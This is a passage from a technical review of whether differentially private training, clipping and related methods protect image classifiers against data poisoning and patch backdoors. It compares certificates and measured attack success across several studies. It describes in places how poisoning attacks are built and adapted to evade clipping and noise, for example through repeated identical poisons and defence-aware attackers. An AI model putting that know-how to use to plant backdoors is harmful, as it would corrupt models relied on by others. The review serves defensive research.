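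| ε | Accuracy with no attack | Certified, k = 2 | Certified, k = 3 | Certified, k = 5 | Certified, k = 10 | Lowest measured accuracy, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | 88.1% | 17.7% | 1.4% | 0% | 0% | 85.3% |
| 0.65 | 87.4% | 28.2% | 4.3% | 0% | 0% | 85.1% |
| 0.53 | 86.5% | 37.8% | 11.5% | 0% | 0% | 84.7% |
| 0.32 | 85.2% | 48.5% | 21.9% | 0.4% | 0% | 82.4% |

With ten malicious users, the certificates covered no images, yet none of the four attacks brought the private models' accuracy below 82%. With the same number of attackers, the backdoor cut the accuracy of ordinary federated averaging from 88% to 51%. However, taking the median of the users' updates, which adds no privacy noise, kept accuracy at 88% against that backdoor. The private models' resistance therefore doesn't show that a privacy guarantee is needed to stop these attacks.

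The second kind of certificate is a lower bound on the attacker's loss, and it extends the theorem of Ma and colleagues to federated learning. For a backdoor, this loss is the model's average loss on triggered images when scored against the attacker's label. The measured loss was close to the bound for small k, and closer still when the attackers poisoned more of their own data. The gap was wider for larger k, which could mean that the attacks were too weak or that the bound is too loose.

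A smaller ε always raised the certified attack cost, whereas certified accuracy peaked at an intermediate ε. The results differ because a noisy model that has low confidence on every image can still have a high certified attack cost, but the images it misclassifies do not count toward certified accuracy.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate for k points holds against any attack that changes at most k training examples, including attacks nobody has invented yet, but it gives no guarantee against attacks that change more than k.

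The certificate also applies only to the averaged classifier, while most trainers release a single model. In the worked example with ε = 0.5 and two poisoned points, the average confidence outside class A could rise from 10% to 27%. More than a quarter of training runs could then produce a model that misclassifies the image, and the certificate would still be valid. Releasing all the models instead weakens the privacy guarantee, because simple accounting adds up the ε of every run. Xie and colleagues compromise on CIFAR by training 70 models at ε = 0.145 each. This gives a total of ε ≈ 10.15 and certifies robustness against about four malicious users, but with only 80% confidence.

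A certificate applies only to the image it was computed for, so certifying a clean photograph of a stop sign does not cover the same photograph with a trigger patch on it. To certify the patched photograph separately, the defender would need to know the trigger. Even then, the certified answer could be wrong because of the baseline trigger response. Xie and colleagues followed the usual practice of computing certified accuracy on clean test images.

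*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) addresses this problem with a joint certificate, which covers changes to the training set and the test image together. The method adds Gaussian noise to both the training gradients and the test image, and uses privacy-accounting software to combine the two guarantees. The certificate limits the length of the change to the test image, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. One of the MNIST experiments allows a length of 0.2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white is a change of length 1, so that certificate would not cover even the one-pixel trigger of Gu and colleagues.

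### Certifying more points

The same work also gets larger certificates out of DP-SGD by using all the (ε, δ) pairs that a training run satisfies. When the noise is large and the sampling probability small, DP-SGD behaves almost like plain Gaussian noise, and the condition is approximately

k < (Φ⁻¹(F_A) − Φ⁻¹(F_B)) / 2μ.

The CIFAR-10 experiments use a noise multiplier of 3 and batches of about 128 from 50,000 images. Eight passes through the data give μ ≈ 0.048, or ε ≈ 0.15 at δ = 10⁻⁵. If the averages are 0.9 and 0.05, the condition of Xie and colleagues would certify nine added or removed images at that ε, while the Gaussian version would certify about 30.

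Liu, Cullen and colleagues had already proposed tighter certificates for individual predictions of DP-SGD models in *Enhancing the Antidote* (2023). According to *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks*, the 2023 paper's group-privacy proof wrongly assumes that r changed examples can shift the sum of clipped gradients no more than one example can. The shift can be r times as large. For ten examples, the corrected bound must use one tenth of the noise multiplier, so the original certificates are not reliable. The 2026 experiments produce larger certificates than the corrected version.

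They also include a comparison with Deep Partition Aggregation, which does not use DP. It splits the training set into separate parts by a fixed rule, trains an ordinary model on each and takes a majority vote. An added or removed image affects only one model. With 100 parts and a vote of 90 to 5, the attacker would have to corrupt 43 models to change the answer, so the method certifies the prediction against up to 42 added or removed images. It needs only 100 models and has no sampling error. *Run-Off Election* (2023) improves on the certificates for such ensembles.

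A random choice among the 100 parts satisfies differential privacy (DP) with ε = 0 and δ = 1% for one changed example. This guarantee is useless for privacy but enough for a certificate, so someone who only wants protection from poisoning does not need to start with DP.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) treats certification as an optimisation problem. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) uses f-divergences, a family of measures of how much two probability distributions differ. One of these measures underlies (ε, δ)-DP.

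*DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) obtains DP by changing the training images instead of adding noise to gradients. It uses mixup, which blends several images into one, and then adds Laplacian noise. The paper tests this defence on CIFAR-10 against gradient matching, an attack that alters training images so that their gradients push the model towards a chosen mistake. The theoretical privacy guarantee was a good predictor of how well the defence worked. A related augmentation called MaxUp stopped the attack completely when combined with enough noise, but the paper's proof covers only mixup. The results are measurements on one attack, which does not use a patch trigger, and they do not certify individual predictions.

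Certificates for private training are still far too weak to cover common patch attacks. With averages of 0.9 and 0.05, certifying against the 100 added digits of the MNIST attack in the lecture notes would require μ ≈ 0.015. Reaching that μ in the CIFAR-10 setup above would take roughly three times as much noise, and the averages would have to stay about the same despite it. The 2,500 images that Razmi and colleagues altered count as 5,000 additions and removals, which would require about 160 times the setup's original noise. A network would be unlikely to learn anything from such noisy gradients. To cover the same attack, Deep Partition Aggregation would have to split the training data into more than 5,000 parts of about ten images each, which would also make learning difficult.

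## Measured attack success on image classifiers trained with DP-SGD

The proofs give no useful limit once an attacker has poisoned hundreds of images, so experiments are needed to find out whether private training stops such an attack. The most direct experiments are by Razmi and colleagues (2023, revised 2024), who planted patch backdoors in two image datasets, trained classifiers with DP-SGD under many settings, and measured clean accuracy and ASR for each.

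### The main experiment

On MNIST they trained a small convolutional network from scratch. On CIFAR-10 they used ResNet50, a large network pretrained on ImageNet, to extract features from each image, and trained only a new two-layer classification head on those features. Their one-class attack put the patch on half the base class, or 2,500 images on CIFAR-10 and about 3,000 on MNIST. They left out data augmentation (random crops, flips and similar changes to the training images) because it weakens backdoors on its own and would have made the effect of privacy harder to isolate.

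Without DP, the CIFAR-10 model had a clean accuracy of 91.24% and an ASR of 98.1%. The MNIST model had 98.92% and 100%.

Training only the head makes private learning on CIFAR-10 much easier, because DP-SGD adds noise to every weight it trains and the head has only about half a million of the network's more than 20 million weights. At ε = 2, the private head reached 88.67% accuracy in one of the experiments below, whereas Abadi and colleagues got 67% at the same ε without ImageNet features.

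Training only the head also restricts the attack, because the head can use the patch only as far as the ImageNet features capture it. They clearly do capture it, since the ordinary model reached 98.1% attack success. But a network trained from scratch could learn its own detector for the patch, and the CIFAR-10 results don't test that case. The privacy guarantee also doesn't cover ImageNet, so it would not limit an attacker who had poisoned the pretraining data.

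### Noise, clipping and the optimiser

In the first set of runs, Razmi and colleagues fixed the clipping norm at 1.2 and raised the noise multiplier. They used plain SGD at learning rates of 0.1 and 0.01, and RMSProp, which divides each weight's gradient by its typical recent size. More noise generally lowered both accuracy and attack success rate (ASR). SGD reduced ASR more than RMSProp did, with a slightly larger loss of accuracy.

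When both numbers fall, the model may be assigning more stamped images to a third class, which is still a mistake. The study reports only ASR and overall clean accuracy, not the private models' accuracy on stamped images, which would show how often this happened. Since the base class is a tenth of CIFAR-10, a 30-point fall in accuracy on that class would lower overall clean accuracy by only three points.

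In the second set of runs, the researchers fixed the noise multiplier at 5.6 and varied the clipping norm. With batches of 512 images and 50 passes through the data, this gives an ε of roughly 0.5. Although all of these models had the same ε, their attack success rate (ASR) varied considerably. Neither accuracy nor ASR consistently rose or fell as the clipping norm increased, and the patterns differed between the two SGD learning rates. The researchers conclude that a defender who knows nothing about the attack would find it hard to choose a good clipping norm. They also suggest that differences in such settings help explain why earlier studies disagreed about DP-SGD as a defence.

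In this sweep, the runs with heavy noise, a small clipping norm and the lower SGD learning rate went badly wrong. The network seems to have learned the trigger better than the images. Razmi and colleagues speculate that such a network can hardly learn what normal images look like but still picks up a striking, repeated pattern. They did not test this, but the arithmetic of DP-SGD makes it plausible.

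If every gradient is longer than the clipping norm C, halving C halves the whole update, noise included, just as halving the learning rate would. With a small C and a low learning rate, the weights barely move during training, so the network can learn only patterns that produce similar gradients across many images. Gradients from clean images of trucks vary because the trucks vary, but the 2,500 poisoned images all carry the same patch and label. An average batch contains about 26 of them. If their gradients pointed in exactly the same direction, their sum would have length 26C, while the noise in that direction has a standard deviation of 5.6C. Real gradients are less aligned, but they can still stand out from the noise. RMSProp largely cancels the effect of C because it divides the gradient by its recent size.

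A cautious defender could easily combine heavy noise, tight clipping and slow learning, because each seems safe.

### Fewer poisoned images

Half of the base class is far more than an attacker who wants to stay hidden would poison. Razmi and colleagues therefore fixed ε at 1 and varied the share. Accuracy changed little, while ASR rose with the number of poisoned images. When they poisoned 10% of the base class or less, which is up to 500 images on CIFAR-10, DP-SGD stopped the attack almost completely, at a cost of about 10% in accuracy. (A figure caption describes the percentage as a share of the whole training set. On CIFAR-10, however, 10% of the training set would be 5,000 images, the entire base class, so the description in the text is more likely to be right.)

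In a separate search with 10% of the CIFAR-10 base class poisoned, the largest ε (weakest privacy) that kept ASR at or below 1% was 2. This is the best result for DP-SGD in the study. Clean accuracy was 88.67%, less than three points below the ordinary model, so the low ASR cannot be attributed to a ruined classifier. The baseline trigger response also matters little when the ASR is this low.

There is reason to discount this result. The ordinary model's 98.1% attack success rate comes from 2,500 poisoned images, so it isn't comparable to the result for an attack with 500, which might have done less well against ordinary training too. The smaller attack must have had some strength, because its success rate rose above 1% at a larger ε, but it is unclear how much DP-SGD reduced its success.

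The researchers also helped the defence by choosing settings for their comparisons that gave high accuracy and a low ASR, putting accuracy first where the two conflicted. A real defender could not select for low ASR, because measuring it requires knowing the trigger. It's also unclear which settings they picked. In Razmi and colleagues' 2023 version, one table lists RMSProp as the optimiser for DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 and another lists SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 as the best choice. The revised version mentions RMSProp. The optimiser mattered a lot in the sweeps, so anyone trying to reproduce the 88.67% would need to know which one was used.

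They also tracked the loss on clean and poisoned examples during training. Their standard attack poisoned half the base class. Without noise, the loss on poisoned examples fell below the loss on clean ones within the first few passes, so the network learned the backdoor first. At ε = 1, it learned the clean examples first. They suggest stopping private training early, before the network fits the poisoned images. Stopping early would also lower ε.

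### Finding the poisoned examples

If a private model fits poisoned images late or not at all, a defender can use that to find them. *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection Via Differential Privacy* (Du, Jia and Song, 2019) proposed this before Razmi and colleagues ran their tests. The defender trains a model with DP-SGD on the suspect data and ranks the training examples by loss. The poisoned examples should have the highest losses because the model has not learned them.

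The experiment used MNIST and a small convolutional network trained from scratch. The backdoor followed the "all-to-all" design of Gu and colleagues, in which the network has to combine the trigger with the shape of the digit. The trigger was four inverted pixels in the bottom right corner, and the clipping norm was 1. The detection score in the table is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100% if every poisoned image ranks above every clean one and about equal to the poisoned fraction if the ranking is random.

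| Poisoned images | Training | Clean accuracy | ASR | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 (0.5%) | Ordinary | 98.9% | 47.9% | 73.0% |
| 300 (0.5%) | Clipping, no noise | 97.7% | 0.2% | 91.2% |
| 300 (0.5%) | Clipping, σ = 0.1 | 97.6% | 0.3% | 92.2% |
| 600 (1%) | Ordinary | 99.0% | 97.1% | 27.0% |
| 600 (1%) | Clipping, no noise | 97.8% | 0.4% | 92.1% |
| 600 (1%) | Clipping, σ = 0.1 | 97.7% | 0.3% | 94.9% |
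| 3,000 (5%) | Ordinary | 99.1% | 98.1% | 14.9% |
| 3,000 (5%) | Clipping, no noise | 97.5% | 0.3% | 95.3% |
| 3,000 (5%) | Clipping, σ = 0.1 | 97.3% | 0.4% | 95.3% |

As the number of poisoned images grew, ordinary training made them harder to detect, because the network learned them and their loss fell. With clipping, the detection score stayed above 90% in every row. The attack success rate stayed below 0.5% throughout, including in further runs with σ = 0.5 and clipping norms from 0.5 to 3.

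Those attack success rates are about what a model without a backdoor would produce. A network that misclassifies 2.5% of digits, with its errors spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, would give the attacker's label 0.28% of the time. Du and colleagues did not measure how often a model trained without poison gives that label on triggered images, but the poison can account for very little of the reported rates.

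The rows without noise are the most surprising in the table. Clipping alone provides no differential privacy, and σ = 0.1 provides almost none, since one example can shift the sum of gradients by ten times the standard deviation of the noise. Du and colleagues give no ε for these tests. Most of the models had no meaningful privacy, though the paper describes the result as natural robustness in a differentially private model.

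Noise did help in a related test from the same paper, which used an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild its inputs, to find letters hidden among MNIST digits. When letters made up 10% of the data, the detection score was 72% with ordinary training, 78% with clipping alone and 97% with noise at σ = 10. Letters are a more varied kind of outlier than digits with four inverted pixels, so this doesn't show that heavy noise would help against a patch trigger. The paper also reports that a pass through the data with DP-SGD could take up to 80 times as long as in ordinary training.

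Razmi and colleagues found that ASR under DP-SGD rose as they poisoned more of the base class, but Du and colleagues saw no rise even in their largest attack, which poisoned 3,000 images. Du and colleagues spread the poison over all ten digits, so it reached only about 300 images, or 5%, of each class. Razmi and colleagues also found almost no success when they poisoned a similarly small share of the base class. The share of a class that the attacker poisons may therefore predict ASR better than the total number of poisoned images, although the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

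### Whether the bound explains the results

Razmi and colleagues call the failure of small attacks "compatible" with the theorem of Ma and colleagues, which limits the attacker's best possible result according to the number of poisoned points, k. In Razmi and colleagues' best result, k is 500 and ε is 2, so the theorem's exponent, kε, is 1,000. The theorem therefore allows poisoning to multiply the probability of an outcome by up to e^1000, or about 10^434. If the software computed ε for adding or removing a point, the exponent is 2,000.

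The δ term makes the bound vacuous with far fewer poisoned images. At ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵, that term alone exceeds 100% with seven poisoned images. Gaussian accounting doesn't help, because μ is about 0.5 here, and 500 poisoned images would allow a shift of 250 standard deviations in the attacker's odds. To guarantee an ASR of at most 1% from a baseline of 0.5%, the lemma would require an ε below 0.0014, less than a thousandth of the experiment's value.

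For these models, the theorem is compatible with any attack success rate, so its bound can't explain why they resisted 500 poisoned images.

The upward trend in ASR isn't evidence for the theorem either, because although the bound weakens as k grows, ordinary networks also learn a backdoor better from more examples. In the experiments of Du and colleagues, ASR under ordinary training rose from 48% with 300 poisoned images to 97% with 600. A better test would be whether ASR depends on ε as the theorem suggests. When δ is negligible, the bound depends on k and ε only through their product, so if the bound were what limited the attack, a model with half the ε should withstand twice as many poisoned images.

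In the available results, ASR does not track ε. In the clipping sweep of Razmi and colleagues, ASR changed although ε did not. In the experiments of Du and colleagues, clipping without noise defeated the attack even though ε was infinite. In *Amulet*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) link a similar pattern in a text classifier to the same theorem. Their private models resisted 67 poisoned records with nearly the same ASR at ε = 1 and ε = 8, although the theorem's exponents at those budgets are 67 and 536.

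Du and colleagues also proved their own theorem, which has the same problem. It gives a lower limit on how much a private model's loss on outliers exceeds its loss on normal data, and the limit contains the term e^(cε) for c outliers. Losses in the theorem lie between 0 and 1, so the limit drops below zero once cε exceeds about 0.4. For their smallest attack, with 300 poisoned images, this happens once ε exceeds about 0.0014.

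### Voting and noisy labels

If the privacy guarantee isn't what stops the attack, methods with a weaker guarantee, or none, might work just as well. Razmi and colleagues tested three other private methods, and their results support this.

PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles) splits the private data into separate parts and trains one "teacher" model on each. The teachers vote on labels for a set of public images, and a "student" model learns from those labels, not from the attacker's. Noise added to the votes provides DP. The experiments on CIFAR-10 treated 10,000 of the training images as public and usually divided the other 40,000 among 200 teachers, so each teacher had 200 images.

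The most important factor was a threshold that lets the student ignore any image on which too few teachers agree. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, the threshold was 180 votes out of 200. The teachers tended to disagree about stamped images, so the threshold removed many of them from the student's training set, along with other uncertain images. This lowered ASR with little loss of accuracy. With half the base class poisoned, each teacher would have had about ten poisoned images among its 200 training images, so the method can't have worked by keeping most teachers clean.

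PATE performed best of all the methods when it added no noise, but that setting gives no privacy guarantee. Adding enough noise to the votes to lower the ASR also cut accuracy sharply, and even a noise level of 175 left ε at 4. Razmi and colleagues conclude that a model trained with a privacy guarantee has an inherent advantage against backdoors. Their PATE results don't fit that conclusion well, because most of the protection came from the vote and the threshold rather than the noise.

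The other two methods provide label privacy, a weaker guarantee that covers changes to an example's label but not to the image. They need less noise than full DP.

- LP-2ST trains in two stages. It replaces some labels at random, trains a first model on part of the data, and uses that model's predictions to narrow down the labels it can choose from when it randomises the rest. At ε = 1, choosing among all ten classes would keep the true label only 23% of the time, while choosing between the two likeliest would keep it 73% of the time, if it is one of them.
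- ALIBI adds noise to all the labels once, before training, and then uses Bayesian inference during training to estimate what the original labels were.

LP-2ST at ε = 1 had 78% accuracy and a 39% ASR against the standard attack on half the base class. The researchers suggest that its first model often ranks the base and target classes as the two most likely labels for an image with the trigger, so the randomisation has a fair chance of restoring the correct label. With ALIBI, accuracy and ASR fell in proportion as the noise increased.

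Label privacy doesn't fully cover an attacker who changes both the image and the label. Its guarantee compares training on the poisoned data with training on the same patched images with their original labels. This comparison is useful to a defender because a patch on correctly labelled base-class images gives the network no reason to predict the target class. But the guarantee also weakens as the number of poisoned images, k, grows, so it is just as vacuous at 500.

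The search for an ASR of at most 1%, with 10% of the CIFAR-10 base class poisoned, covered all four methods.

| Method | Guarantee covers | Largest ε | Clean accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | Whole examples | 2 | 88.67% | 140 s |
| PATE without noise | Nothing | Infinite | 85.02% | 220 s |
| ALIBI | Labels only | 2 | 89.53% | 59 s |
| LP-2ST | Labels only | 0.9 | 79.9% | 58 s |

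ALIBI was slightly more accurate than DP-SGD and took less than half the time, though their ε values measure different things and can't be compared. The 2023 version proposed label privacy as a faster and more accurate alternative to DP-SGD and PATE. The revised abstract drops that sentence, which seems right given LP-2ST's accuracy. The researchers averaged ten runs for both label-privacy methods because they found them less stable than the others, but they don't mention averaging runs for DP-SGD. The gap of less than one point between ALIBI and DP-SGD could therefore be chance.

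### Attackers who know the defence

None of the attackers described so far adapted to private training; they all stamped a fixed patch. Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020) measured how much adapting can help an attacker in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, but not for a patch trigger.

The study focused on data augmentation and compared it with DP-SGD against an attack called Witches' Brew. The attack makes hard-to-see changes to training images, leaving their labels correct, so that the trained model will misclassify one particular photograph chosen in advance. The attacker could alter 500 images, or 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, and the victim was a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. In the adaptive version, the attacker designed the changes using networks trained with the same defence as the victim.

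| Training | Success, standard attack | Success, adaptive attack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| DP-SGD, noise 0.01 | 77% | 86% | 91.3% |
| DP-SGD, noise 0.05 | 1% | 40% | 81.6% |
| Mixup of four images | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.6% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |

Mixup blends images, CutMix pastes a piece of one image onto another, cutout blanks out part of an image, and MaxUp trains on whichever of several altered copies gives the highest loss. DP-SGD with the larger amount of noise almost completely stopped the standard attack, but the adaptive attack still succeeded 40% of the time, and accuracy fell by over ten points. MaxUp did better against the adaptive attack and lowered accuracy by six points. The figures are averages over 20 runs, so the 40% could be off by about 20 points either way, but that error is far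 too small to explain the gap between 1% and 40%. The table gives noise levels rather than values of ε, which Borgnia and colleagues do not report.

They also tested a patch backdoor, but without DP-SGD. They stamped a 4×4 patch on training images from the target class, left the labels unchanged, and checked whether the patch made the network classify images from another class as the target. With all 5,000 target-class images stamped, ordinary training gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% and a clean accuracy of 85%. CutMix cut the ASR to 36% and raised accuracy to 94%, probably because it often cuts the patch apart and makes the network learn what the target class looks like. Mixup had no effect. With 500 stamped images, the ASR was 57% for ordinary training, 42% for mixup and 23% for CutMix.

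Razmi and colleagues reduced the attack success rate to 1% with the same number of poisoned images, but this doesn't show that DP-SGD beats CutMix, because their attack changed the labels, they used a different network with frozen features, and they turned augmentation off. A fair comparison would run both defences, separately and together, against the same attack. It would also matter to practitioners, because augmentation is a small change to ordinary training, while DP-SGD computes a separate gradient for every example.

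A patch attacker has less to optimise than one who uses Witches' Brew, but could still choose the pattern, the images to stamp and their number with clipping in mind. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) reports that clipping makes ordinary backdoors much weaker even without noise, and develops poisoned examples whose gradients remain distinctive after clipping. The paper used these examples to measure privacy rather than the ASR of a practical attack, but its results suggest that Du and colleagues found near-zero ASRs partly because their attacker did not account for clipping.

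Other triggers have had less attention. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022) includes tests of DP-SGD at several noise levels against four attacks: a BadNets patch, a pattern blended into the image, a "label-consistent" attack in which the poisoned images keep their correct labels, and WaNet, which warps the image slightly. The tests with the patch and the blended pattern cover CIFAR-10, ImageNet and VGGFace2, a collection of face photographs. Razmi and colleagues did not try an attack that leaves labels correct, which would be a particularly useful test for the label-privacy methods because randomising labels wouldn't remove a mismatch that the attacker never created.

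A limited search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no new ASR measurements for image classifiers trained with DP-SGD by a single party, whether trained from scratch, attacked with blended or clean-label triggers, or facing an attacker who adapts. The recent measurements it found come from other settings, such as the text classifier of Waheed and colleagues and the federated models in *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026). In federated learning, the attacker runs part of the training and can skip the clipping and noise. At ε = 1, attackers who skipped them reached an ASR close to 100% when there was no other defence, while those who followed the private procedure had a much lower ASR.

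## Which part of private training weakens a backdoor

A backdoor may fail against DP-SGD because of the clipping, the noise, or underfitting, where the model learns less overall. The privacy guarantee itself is an unlikely cause in patch attacks, because they poison so many examples that the guarantee allows any attack success rate. The guarantee also requires noise, yet clipping without noise stopped the patch attack of Du and colleagues, and PATE worked best for Razmi and colleagues when it added no noise.

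### The gradients of poisoned examples

Data poisoning can affect a network only through the gradients of the poisoned examples. In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) therefore compared those gradients with the gradients of clean examples during ordinary training. They tracked the ratio of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones.

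Some of the poisoned images contradicted the clean data because they showed dresses with a coat laid over them but were still labelled "dress". These images produced gradients that were longer than the gradients from clean images and opposed them.

The gradients behaved differently when the trigger was a patch. Hong and colleagues took a network already trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing, and continued training it with about 600 extra images (1% of the training set) that had a white square in the top left corner and the label "coat". Early on, the poisoned gradients again differed clearly from the clean ones. By the end of 20 passes, the length ratio had moved towards zero, which means that the poisoned gradients had become much shorter than the clean ones because the network had learned the trigger. The cosine had also moved towards zero, which means that learning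 the trigger hardly interfered with recognising clothes.

Clipping shortens only gradients longer than C. It can therefore slow the learning of a trigger while the poisoned gradients are long, but it does not remove a trigger the network has already learned. The early difference in length may also be smaller in a network trained from scratch, because this network could already classify the clean images, so their gradients were short from the start. With the dresses and coats, Hong and colleagues found a larger ratio when they retrained an existing model than when they trained one from scratch.

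### One poisoned record and several

Hong and colleagues then trained models with DP-SGD and the related DP-Adam, varying the clipping norm and the noise separately. They did not calculate ε, and many of their settings give no meaningful privacy.

Their main targeted attack tries to make the model misclassify one test example. The attacker picks an example of another class and alters it slightly, keeping its correct label, until the model's internal representation of it is close to that of the target. The victim then retrains an existing model on data that includes the altered example. On Purchase-100, a set of customer purchase records in 100 classes, a single poisoned example succeeded against ordinary logistic regression for 46.58% of targets. Clipping gradients at 0.1 without adding noise cut this to 9.33% and reduced the model's accuracy by less than a tenth.

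Clipping alone also worked on FashionMNIST, where it cut the attack's success rate to 1.33% with a 4% relative loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the success rate from 50% to 21%, but the model lost 48% of its accuracy. A CIFAR-10 run with a noise multiplier of 0.4 had about the same success rate and lost only 15% of its accuracy, so clipping alone does not always preserve more accuracy than training with noise.

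The gradients changed as expected. In one example from Purchase-100, the poisoned gradient was on average 7.46 times as long as a clean one in ordinary training and 1.14 times as long with DP-SGD. If a patch attack poisoned 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images and training used batches of 512, an average batch would contain about five poisoned images. At a ratio of 7.46, those five would supply 7% of the total length of the batch's gradients, and at 1.14 they would supply about 1%. Clipping would thus remove most of their extra influence but leave them the influence that any five images have.

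An attacker can make up for this by adding more poisons. When Hong and colleagues allowed several poisons per target on Purchase-100, the attack succeeded at least 94.67% of the time at every clipping norm they tried. Tightening the norm from 8.0 to 0.1 only raised the average number of poisons needed from 1.08 to 5.43. They attribute this to several poisons landing in the same batch. But that would seldom happen with about five poisons among 10,000 records and randomly drawn batches of 100, so it seems more likely that the poisons' effects add up over many batches.

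Strong noise did stop the attack with several poisons. At a noise multiplier of 0.4, the attack's success rate fell to 7.14% and the attacker needed 27.5 poisons on average, but the logistic model lost 75% of its accuracy. At a noise multiplier of 1.0, the attack never succeeded against a small neural network, but the network lost 61% of its accuracy. Hong and colleagues point out that DP-SGD adds the same amount of noise throughout training, while the gradients shrink as the model learns. They suggest scaling the noise to the average gradient length, which would give up the privacy guarantee.

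Repetition is an even bigger problem for clipping. Hong and colleagues also tested two attacks meant to lower a model's overall accuracy, using logistic regression to separate dresses from coats. When the attacker flipped labels at random, with poison equal to 40% of the clean data, accuracy fell by 2.8% in ordinary training and by 1.1% with clipping at 4.0. An optimised attack with the same amount of poison lowered accuracy by 17.8% in ordinary training and by 21.7% with clipping at 2.0. Of its 4,320 poisons, 3,970 were copies of one coat image and 350 were copies of two dress images. Copies of the same image produce identical gradients, which still add up after clipping. Hong and colleagues call the attack unrealistic, but a patch attack also relies on repetition, since every poisoned image carries the same pattern and often the same label.

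One experiment by Hong and colleagues shows protection that the privacy guarantee cannot explain. They trained a logistic model on clean data with clipping and a little noise (σ = 0.01), then retrained it on poisoned data with an ordinary optimiser. A single poison succeeded for 13 of 78 targets (16.67%), compared with 34 of 73 when both stages used ordinary training. The poisoned record was not in the private stage's data, so no guarantee covered it, and the protection must have come from the weights that stage produced. On a toy dataset, they found that a model trained with DP-SGD was more confident close to its decision boundary, and they suggest that an attacker then has to move the weights further. With several poisons, the attack still always succeeded, although it needed 3.47 on average instead of 1.79.

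None of these tests used a patch. Razmi and colleagues describe the backdoor results of Hong and colleagues as "not promising", but Hong and colleagues do not report the ASR of a patch trigger under DP-SGD in either the main text or the appendices. They used the white squares only to measure gradients under ordinary training. Razmi and colleagues may be referring to the attack with several poisons, which Hong and colleagues say works partly by inserting new features, as a patch does.

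### A private algorithm that made poisoning worse

If the privacy guarantee itself protected against poisoning, any algorithm with the same ε should help. Oprea and Jagielski tested this with objective perturbation, which adds a random linear term to the training loss. As ε grows, this method becomes ordinary logistic regression, so comparing the two isolates the effect of privacy.

The attack was simple. For each target, they replaced five training examples with copies of the target that carried the wrong label. They then measured two things. The first is vulnerability, which compares the defended model with an ordinary one:

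V = (L_private,poisoned − L_ordinary,clean) / (L_ordinary,poisoned − L_ordinary,clean).

Each L is the target's average loss against its correct label over many training runs. V is 0 if the defence completely undoes the attack and 1 if the defence has no effect. The other measure, friendly fire, is the probability that the defence raises the loss on a given example by more than a threshold T.

| ε | Median V, synthetic points | Median V, MNIST (3 or 5) | Private accuracy, MNIST |
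|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.32 | 27.28 | 91.4% |
| 1 | 2.00 | 16.52 | 94.9% |
| 2 | 1.16 | 9.23 | 97.2% |

Every lower quartile is above 1, so the private models did worse than ordinary ones on at least three quarters of the targets. They did even worse with more privacy (smaller ε), and friendly fire also rose. At ε = 1 on MNIST, the median probability that privacy raised an example's loss by more than 0.1 was 28%.

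The numerator of V compares a private model trained on poisoned data with an ordinary model trained on clean data, so it includes the damage that privacy does on its own. A median of 16.52 therefore does not mean that poisoning had 16 times as much effect on the private model. In a hypothetical example, poisoning raises the ordinary model's loss on a target from 0.05 to 0.06 and the private model's from 0.20 to 0.21. The increase is 0.01 in both cases, yet V is 16. Five wrong labels among the more than 11,000 threes and fives in MNIST have little effect on ordinary logistic regression, which makes the denominator small and V large.

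Including that damage makes sense for someone deciding whether to adopt DP, because they care about the final error, but it makes V less useful for finding out what weakens an attack. For a backdoor, the better comparison is the same private algorithm's baseline trigger response.

Oprea and Jagielski also found that the points most harmed by poisoning tend to be the ones that private models most often misclassify. For 100 targets, they compared the error caused by one poisoned example with the share of private models that classified the target correctly. The correlation was −0.96 on the synthetic data and −0.83 on MNIST.

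To explain why others had seen DP-SGD resist poisoning, they trained logistic models on MNIST with clipping but no noise. They used 20 targets, again with five mislabelled copies of each.

| Clipping norm | Clean accuracy | Median V | Share of targets on which clipping helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7% | 1 | – |
| 0.4 | 95.3% | 0.94 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 94.7% | 0.24 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 93.0% | 1.95 | 45% |
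| 0.05 | 88.0% | 5.67 | At most 25% |

Oprea and Jagielski conclude that clipping offers some protection, and it clearly did better than objective perturbation. But the shares in the middle rows correspond to 10, 12 and 9 targets out of 20, about what a coin toss would give. The best median, 0.24, came with an upper quartile of 2.08, so clipping at least doubled the effect for a quarter of the targets. Tighter clipping, at a norm of 0.05, made most targets easier to attack. These results suggest that clipping can help but doesn't guarantee protection. They are much weaker evidence for clipping than the near-zero attack success rates that Du and colleagues measured on patches.

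A defender of DP-SGD can reply that objective perturbation is a different algorithm. It adds one random term to the loss and then minimises the result fully, so the poisoned points keep influencing the weights until training reaches the minimum. DP-SGD clips gradients and adds noise at every step, and it stops after a fixed number of steps. It has also resisted hundreds of stamped images in neural networks, and a result from five copies of one digit in a logistic model doesn't contradict that. Oprea and Jagielski accept much of this argument, allowing that clipping or noise may affect the optimisation in ways the privacy guarantee doesn't capture, and that private training may work differently in large networks.

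Defending DP-SGD this way means giving up the claim that privacy itself protects against backdoors. The clipped networks of Du and colleagues resisted 3,000 poisoned examples without any privacy guarantee, whereas objective perturbation did not help against five, even with a guarantee of ε = 1.

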